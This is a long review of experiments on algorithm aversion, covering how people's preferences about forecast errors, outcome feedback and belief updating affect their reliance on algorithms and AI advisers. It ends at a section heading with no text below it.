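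A driver can have a better chance of being exactly right than an algorithm that forecasts the average. Suppose a level crossing is open on half of all trips, which then take 30 minutes, and closed on the other half, which take 50. If the algorithm forecasts 40 minutes, it is always off by 10. If the driver guesses 30, the guess is exactly right half the time and off by 20 minutes otherwise. The average error is 10 minutes either way, so a driver with diminishing sensitivity to error should guess 30.

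Dietvorst and Bharti concluded that better technology won't lead people to use algorithms in inherently uncertain fields, since no algorithm can remove the noise. The level crossing case suggests that designers could partly overcome this reluctance by choosing which kind of errors the algorithm makes.

### Which predictions people prefer

Dietvorst's 2025 paper reports 16 studies of that choice. In one, 250 people saw a flight's last 63 departure times and predicted the next one. The mean was 6:18, the median 6:13 and the most common time 6:10. Predicting the mean would have minimised the expected squared error, and predicting the median would have minimised the expected average error. The largest group, 41%, predicted the most common time. In a similar task about spots on flower petals, 68% predicted the most common value.

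Confusion about averages is unlikely to explain why people chose the most common value, because those who did better on a short test of number skills chose it more often. However, participants earned no money for their predictions, and some may have thought the question asked for the most likely outcome.

Dietvorst also asked people how happy they would be with errors of different sizes in the petal task. On a nine-point scale, being off by one rather than exactly right lowered their rating by 2.30 points, and each further unit of error lowered it by at most 0.95. When people predicted the roll of a die, the first unit of error lowered the rating by 5.25 points and each further unit by at most 0.20. The die result is weaker evidence about forecasts, since people usually think of a bet on a die as won or lost.

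In the studies closest to real reliance, participants watched forecasts and outcomes, then chose a forecaster whose accuracy would determine their bonus. In one, 87% of 502 people chose a model that had been exactly right six times out of nine and off by 3, 7 and 11 the other three times. The alternative was never exact but avoided the largest errors. The bonus decreased as the squared error increased, so the popular choice cost people about 6 cents out of an expected $1.07. But the popular model had the smaller average error, 2.3 against 3.2. People who counted every unit of error equally would have chosen it too, so this result doesn't establish diminishing sensitivity.

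A better test used an imaginary machine that turned three numbers into their weighted sum, plus or minus 1 at random. For 20 rounds, 501 people forecast the machine's output, then saw a model's forecast and the right answer. For half the people, the model left out the random part, so it was always off by 1. For the others, the model included a guess at the random part, so it was exact half the time and off by 2 the rest. Both models had an average error of 1, compared with 1.77 for the participants, and their forecasts carried the same expected bonus.

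Only 36% of people bet on the steady model rather than their own forecasts, while 51% bet on the model that was sometimes exact. The two models had the same amount of noise and the same average error, so the 15-point difference is good evidence that the pattern of errors affects reliance.

The study also shows that diminishing sensitivity leaves much unexplained. Nobody could expect to guess the random part correctly more than half the time, so no forecaster could expect to beat the model that guessed, either on average error or on how often it was exactly right. Yet 49% of people turned it down. They may have overestimated their own ability, or enjoyed making the forecast enough to give up a few cents. In the 2015 experiments, many people also bet against a model even though they thought it was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

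People will also give up some exact forecasts to avoid large errors. When Dietvorst offered 504 people a choice between a model that was always off by 1 and one that was exact twice in ten rounds but off by 4 or 8 in the rest, 92% chose the steady model. Both choices paid the same on average. Only someone with an α below 0.128, who cares about almost nothing except perfect forecasts, would have preferred the erratic model. A person who followed the square-root rule would also have chosen the steady one.

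Dietvorst suggests that designers could get people to use algorithms more by building them around these preferences, and perhaps by giving ranges, which are right more often than single figures. Designing for these preferences has a drawback if large errors do serious harm. The number-machine model that guessed the random part had twice the average squared error of the steady one, and its answers looked more precise but contained no additional information.

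### A mistake or a preference?

Diminishing sensitivity is reasonable when only near-exact answers are useful. Suppose the errors in the first example are minutes by which a forecast was too short, and the driver allows 15 minutes to spare for each of two flights. The driver would miss both flights by following the algorithm but only one by following the human, and being 44 minutes late for that flight is no worse than being 20 minutes late. The human is the better forecaster for this purpose, despite the larger average error.

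Even so, if the algorithm's forecasts are always 20 minutes too short, the driver would do better still by adding 20 minutes to them. The penalty formula ignores the direction of errors, so it doesn't distinguish forecasts that are always too short from forecasts that are sometimes too short and sometimes too long.

This preference for a chance at a perfect forecast leads to worse outcomes when larger errors do more harm. Chicago Booth gives the example of managers who trust a human's sales forecast, hoping it will be perfect, and end up paying for unnecessary stock. Trusting the human is a mistake by a manager's own standard if they would call that outcome a waste, but not for someone who forecasts only for the satisfaction of being right.

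It's harder to defend people who want near-perfect answers where nobody can provide them. In a recording for Chicago Booth, Dietvorst describes blackjack players who buy a strategy card that lists the best move for every hand. They soon stop following it because they still lose about as many hands as they win. They lose more often when they play by instinct, and the next card dealt is no easier to predict. By contrast, Dietvorst expects people to keep using weather forecasts and driving-time estimates, which are very often close to the truth.

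People may also demand perfection only of the algorithm. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, participants who learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. A preference about errors can't justify this, because a consistent preference would apply to the human and the algorithm alike.

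People seem more even-handed when researchers ask them directly how many errors they would accept. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed 3,086 people in Germany about predictions such as whether an offender would commit another crime. Respondents wanted algorithms to make 14 to 21 fewer errors per 100 cases than they thought algorithms made. The number of errors they would accept did not differ consistently between algorithms and human experts. The survey covered how often predictions are wrong, so it doesn't show how people weigh the size of an error. But it suggests that the default to human judgement arises when people choose a forecaster, not because they hold humans to a lower standard.

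In Dietvorst's betting studies, each choice determined the bonus for a single forecast, so it was natural to hope for an exact hit. He notes that people might care more about average error when they choose a forecaster for many occasions at once. Relying on a forecaster over time is closer to that situation, so his results may overstate how much a preference for exact hits affects long-term reliance.

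At work, people could have a different reason to reject algorithms in noisy fields. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a worker who wants to appear skilled. Highly skilled workers have good information of their own, so they disagree with the algorithm more often, which makes overriding it look like a sign of skill. Less skilled workers then override it too, even when it is more accurate than they are. The less certain the algorithm is, the less a worker loses by bluffing this way, and the more often it happens. The model thus predicts that noise reduces reliance, without assuming that people especially dislike small errors. Reputation is unlikely to explain the results of anonymous online experiments, but it could matter a great deal for a doctor or an analyst.

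### When the reported error shrinks

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) tested whether people are less averse to an AI when its errors are smaller. Participants learned the previous error of either an AI or a human forecaster, then said which of the two they preferred for a statistical prediction task. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error became smaller or the human's became larger. According to a later version of the paper, people also did not abandon the AI when told that both forecasters had the same error.

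People stopped using the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not merely when it was larger than they had expected from the AI. For example, someone who expects the AI to be off by 5 and a human by 15 would keep using the AI after learning that it was off by 10, but stop after learning that it was off by 20. The experimenters describe this as quite rational updating about which forecaster is more competent. The comparison is the right one to make, but it leads to the wrong choice if the person expects too small an error from the human. More feedback on the AI won't correct that mistake, because the mistake is about the human.

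These results are consistent with diminishing sensitivity but don't test it, because a report of the previous error doesn't show whether a forecaster is steady or erratic. They do make it less likely that people penalise an error simply because a machine made it.

How obvious an error is also matters, apart from its size. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. These mistakes reduced reliance more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot, both for a model that estimated quantities and for a large language model that solved reasoning problems. People responded in much the same way when another person made a blatant mistake.

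A strong reaction to a blatant mistake may be justified, because noise can't explain the error. If an app predicts a five-minute drive to a city 300 kilometres away, the app is faulty, whatever the traffic was like.

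## Feedback after every round: reliance in repeated prediction tasks

In many of the experiments described so far, people watched a model make mistakes and then made one choice that determined their pay. Most people who use an AI decide each time whether to rely on it, so they can return to it after it makes mistakes. In most experiments that repeat the decision and give outcome feedback after each round, people come to rely more on a good AI. Bad advice still tends to lower reliance in the next round, and relying more doesn't always improve people's answers much.

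### Predicting second dates

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments of this kind, with 800 online participants from Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event. They saw each person's age and race, the couple's ratings of each other on six qualities such as sincerity and fun, and a score for how similar their interests were. They then estimated the chance that the couple would want a second date, using a slider from 0% to 100%.

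Participants first made predictions about 12 couples without the AI. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI's estimate for each, and could revise their answer. The first two couples were for practice. The AI was right about 79% of the time on couples outside its training data and was more accurate on average than the participants.

Half the participants received outcome feedback after each revised prediction, and the other half saw no results. The feedback screen showed whether the couple had matched, a score for the participant's prediction, and a score for the AI's. On one example screen, the participant had estimated a 51% chance of a match and the AI had estimated 72%. The couple matched, so the participant scored 0.76 and the AI scored 0.92.

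Ahn and colleagues also varied how much they explained the model. A third of the participants saw only its estimates. Another third also saw a bar chart of the facts that most affected the model's estimates overall, and the rest saw a chart of the facts that affected each individual estimate.

Participants made all their own predictions before any feedback arrived, so the feedback could only change how they revised those predictions. Ahn and colleagues measured weight on advice, which they call behavioural trust although it measures reliance. They left out cases where the first prediction was within 15 points of the AI's. They had planned a limit of 5 points, but the main result holds at either limit.

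### Feedback against explanations

The table shows how much each feature raised the weight on advice, in standard deviations. Each estimate is the midpoint of the published 95% interval, which follows in brackets.

| Feature | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Explanation of the model overall | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
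| Explanation of each estimate | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

Feedback had a modest effect in both experiments. Only one of the four estimates for explanations was significant, and it was no longer significant at other limits. All four were positive, so explanations may have helped a little. The intervals also overlap, so the size of feedback's advantage is uncertain. Ahn and colleagues had expected feedback to work best for people without an explanation, but they found no sign of this.

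It makes sense that feedback would do more, because after every couple the feedback screen showed people whether the model's estimate had come true and whether it was better than their own. They couldn't learn either from a chart showing that the model gives a lot of weight to attractiveness.

In the 2015 experiments, by contrast, people who had seen a model make errors were less willing to bet on it, even though that model also predicted better than they did. The difference may be because participants in the dating task could blend the AI's estimate with their own and change their minds each round. They may also have expected less of the model at the start, but Ahn and colleagues did not measure expectations before the feedback began.

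Everyone in the dating task worked with the same good AI, so the results can't show whether feedback helps people tell a good AI from a bad one. The stock-price experiment by Tse and colleagues suggests that it does, because students who had seen practice results gave the bad algorithm much less weight than students who hadn't seen them.

### More reliance, hardly more accuracy

If the AI is better than the person, relying on it more should reduce the person's errors. In the dating task, feedback lowered the average absolute error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the reduction was about 0.05 and not significant, though it was significant at the planned 5-point limit. Feedback did not significantly reduce squared error in either experiment, and the combined estimate was almost exactly zero. The bonus depended on squared error, so people with feedback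 earned practically nothing extra even though they relied more on the AI.

The choice of measure matters because absolute error rewards overconfidence. Suppose a couple really has a 70% chance of a second date:

| Prediction | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When a couple has a 70% chance of matching, predicting 100% instead of 70% lowers the average absolute error but raises the average squared error. The improvement in absolute error may therefore have come from more extreme predictions rather than better knowledge of which couples would match.

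People with feedback became bolder. The share of their answers that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%. For example, a participant who started at 50%, saw the AI's estimate of 70% and moved to 90% went past it, with a weight on advice of 2. The share that moved away from the AI's estimate also rose, from 3% to 7%. Perhaps people were drawn towards the ends of the scale because they saw that every couple either matched or didn't.

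These bolder answers also make the rise in reliance harder to interpret. If one answer in ten goes from a weight of 1 to a weight of 2, the average rises by 0.1, even though no answer has moved closer to the AI's figure.

Ahn and colleagues argue that overtrust (going past the AI's estimate) and undertrust (moving away from it) both reduced the benefit of the advice. Their case is stronger for undertrust. The curve they fitted between weight and improvement peaks at a weight of about 2, so only people who went very far past the AI's estimate did worse as a result. But if the curve uses absolute error, their main measure, it would make bold answers look better than they were.

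### After a bad round

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Ahn and colleagues found that people gave the AI less weight after a round in which they had moved towards its estimate and then learned that their own first answer was better. People who received no feedback showed no such drop. They couldn't have known that the advice had hurt them, so the comparison is good evidence that the drop was a reaction to the result.

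Reliance can rise overall even when a person reacts more strongly to bad advice than to good advice, as long as good rounds are common enough. Suppose each good round raises the person's weight on advice by 0.03 and each bad round lowers it by 0.06. After eight good rounds and two bad ones, the weight has risen by 0.24 and fallen by 0.12, a net increase of 0.12.

Ahn and colleagues also found that people with feedback who gave the AI more weight in one round tended to give it more in the next, and they interpret this as trust growing over time. But the same link would appear if everyone were slowly giving the AI less weight, as long as the people who gave it the most at first continued to give it more than others did. The comparison between groups with and without feedback is much better evidence that feedback increases reliance.

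After advice had made their predictions worse, people with feedback also made larger errors in the next round. The group without feedback showed a weaker link in the same direction, which fell just short of significance. That group was not told when the advice had been wrong, so reduced reliance may explain only part of the extra error.

Without a measure of people's beliefs, it is unclear whether they reacted too strongly. If an AI gives couples a 70% chance of matching and those odds are correct, three in ten still won't match, so one couple that doesn't match is hardly evidence against the AI.

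### Rejecting advice in rock-paper-scissors

*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In the main part, 88 students received advice from an algorithm while each played against another student who had none. Each round, the advised students picked a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept or changed their move. The algorithm looked for patterns in the opponent's past moves, such as a habit of repeating a move that had just won.

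The advice gave only a small advantage. A player who always followed it could expect to win about 35% of rounds and lose 31%, compared with winning 31% and losing 35% without it. With two points for a win and one for a draw, that player would score about 52 points over the whole game instead of 48, but would still lose about 15 rounds. Players rejected half of the recommendations that differed from their first choice, and they scored 50.1 points on average, about the same as their opponents.

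The next table shows how often players rejected advice in the following round. It covers only advice that contradicted their first choice.

| Result of the round | After following the advice | After rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| Draw | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Loss | 37.1% | 58.0% |

Players who had followed the advice responded to the result as one would expect. Players who had rejected it usually rejected it again whatever the result, though less often after a loss, and they treated a draw like a win. Some of the gap between the columns is due to certain players who rejected nearly everything. But the tendency to keep rejecting remained when Gill and colleagues compared rounds played by the same player.

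In rock-paper-scissors, one of the three moves beats the opponent's move, one draws and one loses. A player who rejects the advice and loses can therefore be certain that the advice would have done better, and the players could see this on the screen. Even so, they were more likely to reject the next advice after rejecting advice and losing than after following advice and drawing. This difference remained when the rejected advice would have drawn and disappeared only when it would have won.

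People who reject advice may therefore learn less from its success than people who follow it. Followers easily notice that the advice was right because they win, but people who rejected it have to notice that following it would have won, and these players seem to have paid attention to that only when they had lost. Outside the laboratory, people who reject advice often can't find out how it would have turned out. For example, a driver who ignores an app's route doesn't learn how long it would have taken.

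Gill and colleagues conclude that the students judged the algorithm more strictly than themselves. That fits the way they treated draws, but some of the persistence could have a simpler cause, such as a plan to play by instinct for a few rounds. Against a copy of the algorithm, however, the students rejected 44% of all advice instead of 35%, and losing after following advice no longer made them more likely to reject it.

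### Running totals

One way to make people notice the success of advice they reject is to show them a running total of what it would have earned them. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) did this with 143 students in Germany. In each of 40 rounds, a student either predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, or let an algorithm decide. A correct prediction paid 50 cents. After each round, students saw the new price, their earnings so far, and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

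The students knew from the start that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, and a test question checked that they understood this. Anyone who guessed from the price history would be right about half the time. Students could work out the algorithm's forecast with a pocket calculator, but only five of them consistently did.

In the first five rounds, students chose the algorithm 25% of the time. This rose to 42% in the next five rounds and to 51% in the last five, with almost no increase after round 20. In the last five rounds, 79 students used the algorithm more often than in the first five, 17 used it less often and 47 used it equally often. Only 28% chose it in the first round, so most students were reluctant to use it before they had seen it make a mistake.

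The students already knew the algorithm's accuracy, so they mainly had to learn how poor their own guesses were. Learning this from single results is slow. The table gives the chance that someone who guesses every time makes at least as many correct predictions as the algorithm.

| Rounds played | Chance that the guesser is level or ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 40 | 4% |

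After 40 rounds, the totals almost always give people who make their own predictions a reason to switch to the algorithm, though the result of a single round usually doesn't. Yet students made nearly half of their last five decisions without the algorithm. Choosing their own predictions cost them about €2 each over the whole experiment, out of the €14 they could expect from the algorithm. Filiz and colleagues conclude that overconfidence explains only part of this reluctance, which seems right given how clear the totals were by the last rounds.

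The experiment can't show that the totals caused the increase, because every student saw both totals and single results. Some students may have got tired of guessing. The lack of a no-feedback group matters because Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found in 1986 that feedback made people use a decision rule less. Their participants judged from three grades whether students had made the honours roll, and were given a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Those who received feedback departed from the rule more often than those who didn't, and scored worse than the rule. Perhaps each failure of the rule encouraged them to try a theory of their own.

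Three experiments with psychology students in Sydney used an algorithm that was better than people on some items and worse on others. In the second and third, the students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. They were right more than 90% of the time on easy items but hardly better than chance on hard ones. They could ask for the algorithm's recommendation, which they knew was 70% accurate on both kinds of item. The best strategy was to ask on every hard item and never on an easy one.

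In the second experiment, 162 students asked for the algorithm's help on 30% to 40% of the hard items and 8% of the easy ones. Some of them saw a summary of their own accuracy after every 80 items, but this had no overall effect on how often they asked. In the third experiment, all 65 students saw a summary that also included the algorithm's accuracy. They asked for help more often, on about half of the hard items, and got about 64% of all the hard items right, up from 52% in training. They would have gotten 70% right if they had always followed the algorithm.

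Students who saw no summaries also used the algorithm selectively, so the summaries may not explain this pattern. These students knew the algorithm's accuracy and could probably feel which items were hard, and that may have been enough. The third experiment gave every group summaries and also changed the training and the bonus, so something other than the summaries could have caused the higher number of requests. Even a direct hint that the best strategy was to use the algorithm on the hard items did not significantly increase requests.

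Showing people how accurate both forecasters are may also make them less sensitive to single results. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025), guidance on the accuracy of algorithmic and human forecasts could eliminate the effects of feedback on people's choices between them. Under Bayes' rule, a single result should barely change the judgment of someone who has a long record of both forecasters.

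In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played six games in which AI advisers made recommendations at every decision, but they saw their score only at the end of each game. A bad score didn't show which adviser was wrong, or whether the player was at fault, so the experimenters asked players when they thought each adviser had given incorrect suggestions.

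### Early errors and late errors

Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, the order of an AI's errors doesn't change what a person should believe in the end, but it can greatly affect whether they are still using the AI. Suppose someone would be right 65% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 80% of the time, with a prior strength of 5. If the AI then gets eight of its next ten answers right, their final belief is 12/15, or 0.8, regardless of the order.

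If the two errors come last, the belief never drops below 0.8 and the person keeps using the AI throughout. If the errors come first, the belief drops to 4/7, or 0.57, and the person should switch to their own answers. Two correct answers from the AI would bring the belief back above 0.65, but it stays at 0.57 if the person doesn't see them or take them into account. A person can therefore stop relying on a good AI because of early bad luck, even if they reason correctly at every step.

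The rock-paper-scissors game provides some evidence that early results matter. Players rejected the advice more in later rounds if it would have lost more often in the early ones. This correlation was only 0.14 when Gill and colleagues counted the first five rounds, and it became significant only when they counted 15 or more. Early successes were clearly linked to later reliance from the first five rounds onwards, with a correlation of −0.29 between winning advice and later rejection. With 88 players, these figures are too imprecise to show that successes mattered more, but they don't support the idea that people notice only an algorithm's failures.

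The early errors were not random, either. An unpredictable opponent makes the algorithm fail early and makes its advice less useful later, so players who then rejected more of the advice may have been right to do so.

Reliance can still grow after an early error, as reliance on the algorithm's advice did in the flood-protection task by Leffrang and colleagues. In a Sydney study, 73 students asked an algorithm for help on at least one easy item among the first 20, where they could readily see whether it was wrong. Those who saw it make more mistakes did not clearly ask for less help on hard items later. The students had known from the start that it would be wrong 30% of the time, which may have prepared them for its mistakes.

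None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see the same error early or late, so they can't show which reduces reliance more. In theory, a late error should reduce it less, unless the AI may have changed in the meantime.

### One choice or many

Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* compares single and repeated decisions. Its field data cover 221,000 decisions about insulin doses by patients who could use a dosing algorithm. Patients reduced their use of the algorithm after it made a mistake, but by less than they increased it after a mistake of their own. This is the opposite of the asymmetry that Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015. In a laboratory experiment, reactions to errors favoured humans when people made a single decision and algorithms when they made repeated ones.

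The laboratory result suggests that the two sets of findings can both be correct. The field result alone would be weaker evidence, because patients who gave up on the algorithm entirely after a bad dose may have stopped recording decisions. Those who remained would then look more forgiving than patients in general.

Repeated decisions also give people a good reason to try the algorithm. Someone with 40 rounds ahead can test it for a few rounds without risking much and use what they learn in the rest, which someone who decides only once can't do. But repetition doesn't always lead people to rely on the algorithm. The rock-paper-scissors players kept rejecting advice over 50 rounds. The advantage of following it was small and hard to see in very noisy results, and their habit of rejecting it made the advantage even harder to notice.

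More recent work suggests that the original aversion persists. Müller-Trede and colleagues directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion and found signs that blatant mistakes contributed to the effect. The second dating experiment is the closest thing to a replication of the finding that feedback raises reliance. It used different participants and a different screen and produced almost the same increase.

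## Belief changes compared with Bayes' rule: a three-task experiment of 2026

Judging whether someone over-corrected after an AI's mistake requires knowing their belief before the mistake, their belief afterwards, and how firmly they held the first one. Most of the experiments described so far measured at most one of these. Biswas and colleagues asked about all three and found that people changed their beliefs by about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. They reanalysed the data a few months later and found that two thirds of the stated beliefs had not changed, which makes the earlier result harder to interpret.

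### Three tasks with one AI

Biswas and colleagues recruited 240 American adults through Prolific and gave each three tasks in random order: judging whether a sentence was grammatically correct, planning a one-day trip from a set of facts, and answering everyday questions about images. The simulated AI gave scripted answers, which were right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the picture items. Its errors were placed at random among the ten rounds of each task.

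In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, so they learned whether the AI had been right even when they hadn't used it. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next item right. The data cover 7,200 rounds, each with a result and a new belief.

The AI's accuracy on the grammar task is oddly low. A sentence is either correct or incorrect, so random guessing would be right half the time, and anyone who had worked out the AI's accuracy should have stopped using it for grammar. Biswas and colleagues wanted three accuracy levels that people could easily tell apart and did not try to match a real assistant.

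### Working out how firmly people held their beliefs

Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, how much people should change their belief after a result depends on the strength of their prior, which few could state if asked directly. Before each task, Biswas and colleagues therefore asked participants what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect.

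The further apart the two answers are, the weaker the prior. If the person follows the rule, then

S = 1 / (belief after a success − belief after a failure) − 1

Someone who believes the AI is right 70% of the time, and would move to 73% after a success or 63% after a failure, has a gap of 0.10 and a prior strength of 9. Someone who also starts at 70% but would move to 85% or 35% has a gap of 0.50 and a prior strength of 1.

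People's real answers often don't fit the formula. A person at 70% might say 75% after a success and 65% after a failure. Both answers sound sensible, but the first implies S = 5 and the second S = 13, so no single prior strength fits both. A person who says that one success or failure wouldn't change their mind has, under this formula, an infinitely strong prior. Biswas and colleagues checked the answers for such problems, and under their strictest rule fewer than half of the 720 sets of answers (one per person and task) were usable.

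### Half the Bayesian rate

For each result, the change that Bayes' rule requires is

(result − belief before it) / (S + t)

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and t counts the results seen so far in the task. With a belief of 0.7 and S = 9, a failure in the first round should lower the belief by 0.7/10, or 7 points.

Biswas and colleagues estimated how much people's stated beliefs changed for each point of change that Bayes' rule required. This slope would be 1 if people followed the rule, higher if they over-reacted, and lower if they updated conservatively. It was 0.52, so where the rule required a drop of 7 points, stated beliefs dropped by between 3 and 4 points on average. This is much smaller than the sharp loss of confidence that the 2015 experiments seemed to show.

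### How much depends on the prior strength

To use more of the data, Biswas and colleagues also tried looser checks, and then assumed a prior strength where a person's own answers were unusable.

| Rule for prior strength | Belief changes used | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Strict checks | 3,430 | 0.52 |
| Looser checks | 5,670 | 0.47 |
| Own answers, otherwise S = 5 | 6,560 | 0.47 |
| Own answers, otherwise S = 10 | 6,560 | 0.49 |
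| Own answers, otherwise S = 20 | 6,560 | 0.49 |

The slope barely changes, but this is a limited test because most sets did not use the assumed value. With that value at S = 10, only 216 of the 656 usable sets relied on it. The others kept the strength that Biswas and colleagues had inferred from people's own answers.

Those 216 sets also have little influence on the slope. In a regression like this one, a result's influence grows with the square of the change the benchmark requires. For a person at 70%, a first failure requires a drop of 35 points if S = 1 and 3.3 points if S = 20, so the first case counts about 110 times as much. The slope therefore mainly describes people who had said a single result would change their minds a lot.

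People may exaggerate when they answer such hypothetical questions. The person who said they would drop from 70% to 35% after a failure might drop only to 50% when they see a real one. They would look conservative because they moved 20 points instead of 35, but 50% is exactly right for someone with a prior strength of 2.5. They may have updated correctly and only misjudged how firmly they held their belief.

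A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Figures from the reanalysis put the average gap between a participant's belief and the result at about 44.5 points, and the average change in belief, in either direction, at 4.0 points. If everyone had the same prior strength, Bayes' rule would require the following average change over the ten rounds of a task:

| Prior strength | Average change required |
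|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 points |
| 5 | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 1.8 points |

If most people really had a prior strength of 10 or more, they changed their beliefs by more than the rule requires. Some of the 4 points went in the wrong direction, so this doesn't show that anyone over-corrected. But the conclusion that people update too little depends on their answers to the hypothetical questions. The safest reading of the slope is that people reacted about half as much as they had said they would.

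### Two thirds of the reports did not move

In August 2026, Biswas and colleagues used the same data to count how often people changed their stated belief. People gave the same number as before in 67.3% of rounds and changed it by less than 5 points in another 9.1%.

The average slope can be the same for people who always react weakly and people who usually don't react but occasionally react in full. Suppose two people see an AI fail four times, and each failure should lower their belief by 4 points (the required change would actually shrink a little each time).

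| | Bayes' rule | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Failure 2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Failure 3 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Failure 4 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −4 | −1 | −1 |

Both people have a slope of 0.25, and after four failures both are 12 points too optimistic. The kind of updater they are therefore makes little difference to their later decisions, but it matters for anyone who wants to help them. The first person notices every failure but gives each one too little weight. The second person gives the right weight to the failures they notice but overlooks most of them, and might benefit from a summary that makes failures hard to miss.

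The data look more like the second person. The reanalysis gives the slope for successively narrower selections of the reports, with S = 10 wherever a person's own answers were unusable:

| Reports included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Without tasks that a "no change" model describes best | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only tasks with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
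| Only reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

About a third of the reports changed. If people had changed their reports at random, by close to the full Bayesian amount each time, the overall slope would also have been about a third. It was nearly a half because people changed their reports more often when the result surprised them. By the reanalysis's estimates, the odds that someone who thought the AI was 90% accurate would change their report were almost three times as high after a failure as after a success.

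### Why a slope of 0.949 does not make people Bayesian

The last row of the table includes only reports that people had already decided to change. Selecting these reports also selects the larger reactions, which pushes the slope up. Biswas and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that people update almost perfectly whenever they update at all.

Rounding shows how strong this effect can be. For example, someone who always reports to the nearest ten might have a private belief that falls by 3 points after each failure, when it should fall by 6.

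| | Private belief | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 70 |
| After failure 1 | 67 | 70 |
| After failure 2 | 64 | 60 |
| After failure 3 | 61 | 60 |
| After failure 4 | 58 | 60 |

This person learns at exactly half the Bayesian rate in every round. Yet three of the four reports don't change, and the other falls by 10 points when 6 would be right. Someone who looked only at that report would conclude that the person over-reacts.

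The reports look coarse. Only about 1% of them changed by less than 2 points, though under Bayes' rule a person at 80% with a prior strength of 10 should raise their belief by less than 2 points after each success. When people changed their report, they changed it by about 12 points on average. These figures fit rounding, but they would also fit people who ignore most results and then react to one.

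Fatigue is a less likely main cause of the unchanged reports, because participants left most reports unchanged even at the start of a task. They changed 36% or 37% of their reports in each of the first three rounds and between 29% and 33% in each later round. Tired people would produce a decline like this, but so would Bayesians who rounded their answers, because each new result counts for less as results accumulate. Biswas and colleagues also mention the possibility that participants saw little reason to make small changes.

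Some participants seem to have learned nothing, or at least reported no change. The reanalysis compares participants who never changed their report in all 30 rounds with everyone else. The results surprised both groups about equally. The first group's reported beliefs were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while the others' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Rounding can't easily explain 30 identical answers about an AI that was right 30% of the time in one task and 90% in another. These participants may have stopped paying attention to the slider and not reported what they really believed.

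Biswas and colleagues also compared models of how each person's belief developed over a task. A model in which the belief never changes best described 233 of 656 cases. A model that gives successes and failures different weights best described 171, and plain Bayesian updating best described 6. Ten rounds are too few to classify a person reliably. When the researchers simulated people who never changed their belief, their method identified them correctly only 60% of the time, and it did worse with every other type they simulated. Still, the tendency to keep the same belief was partly personal, since the "no change" model best described 42 people in all three tasks and 125 people in none.

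The count of unchanged reports does not depend on rounding or prior strength. Prior strength does affect whether leaving a report unchanged was a mistake, because with a strong enough prior, the correct change is too small to show on a scale of whole numbers. The reanalysis tested other prior strengths only when comparing models. At every strength tested, "no change" was the best description more often than any other model, in 27% to 34% of cases. The reanalysis gives the slope of 0.949 for only one set of assumptions.

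### From belief to reliance

A change in stated belief affects reliance only if people act on it. In the original analysis, people who thought more highly of the AI let it answer more often, and people who were more confident in themselves let it answer less often. For someone equally likely to use the AI or answer themselves, 10 more points of belief in the AI raised the chance of using it to about 55%, while 10 more points of self-confidence lowered it to about 46%.

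Biswas and colleagues describe belief in the AI as the main influence, and they write in their introduction that self-confidence stopped mattering once they took beliefs into account. Their results contradict the second claim, because the estimated effect of self-confidence was slightly larger in the model that included beliefs. The first claim is doubtful too, because the difference between the effects of belief and self-confidence was small compared with the uncertainty in each. A person who simply compared the AI's chance of being right with their own would give the two equal weight, and the data are consistent with that.

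These figures also suggest that a single result changed reliance very little. Beliefs changed by an average of 4 points after a result, which would move someone from a 50% chance of using the AI to about 52%.

At the same stated belief, people used the AI more for travel and pictures than for grammar. The AI was better at those two tasks, so perhaps people had noticed more than they reported on the slider. Or they may have found planning a trip more tedious than reading a sentence.

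### After an obvious mistake

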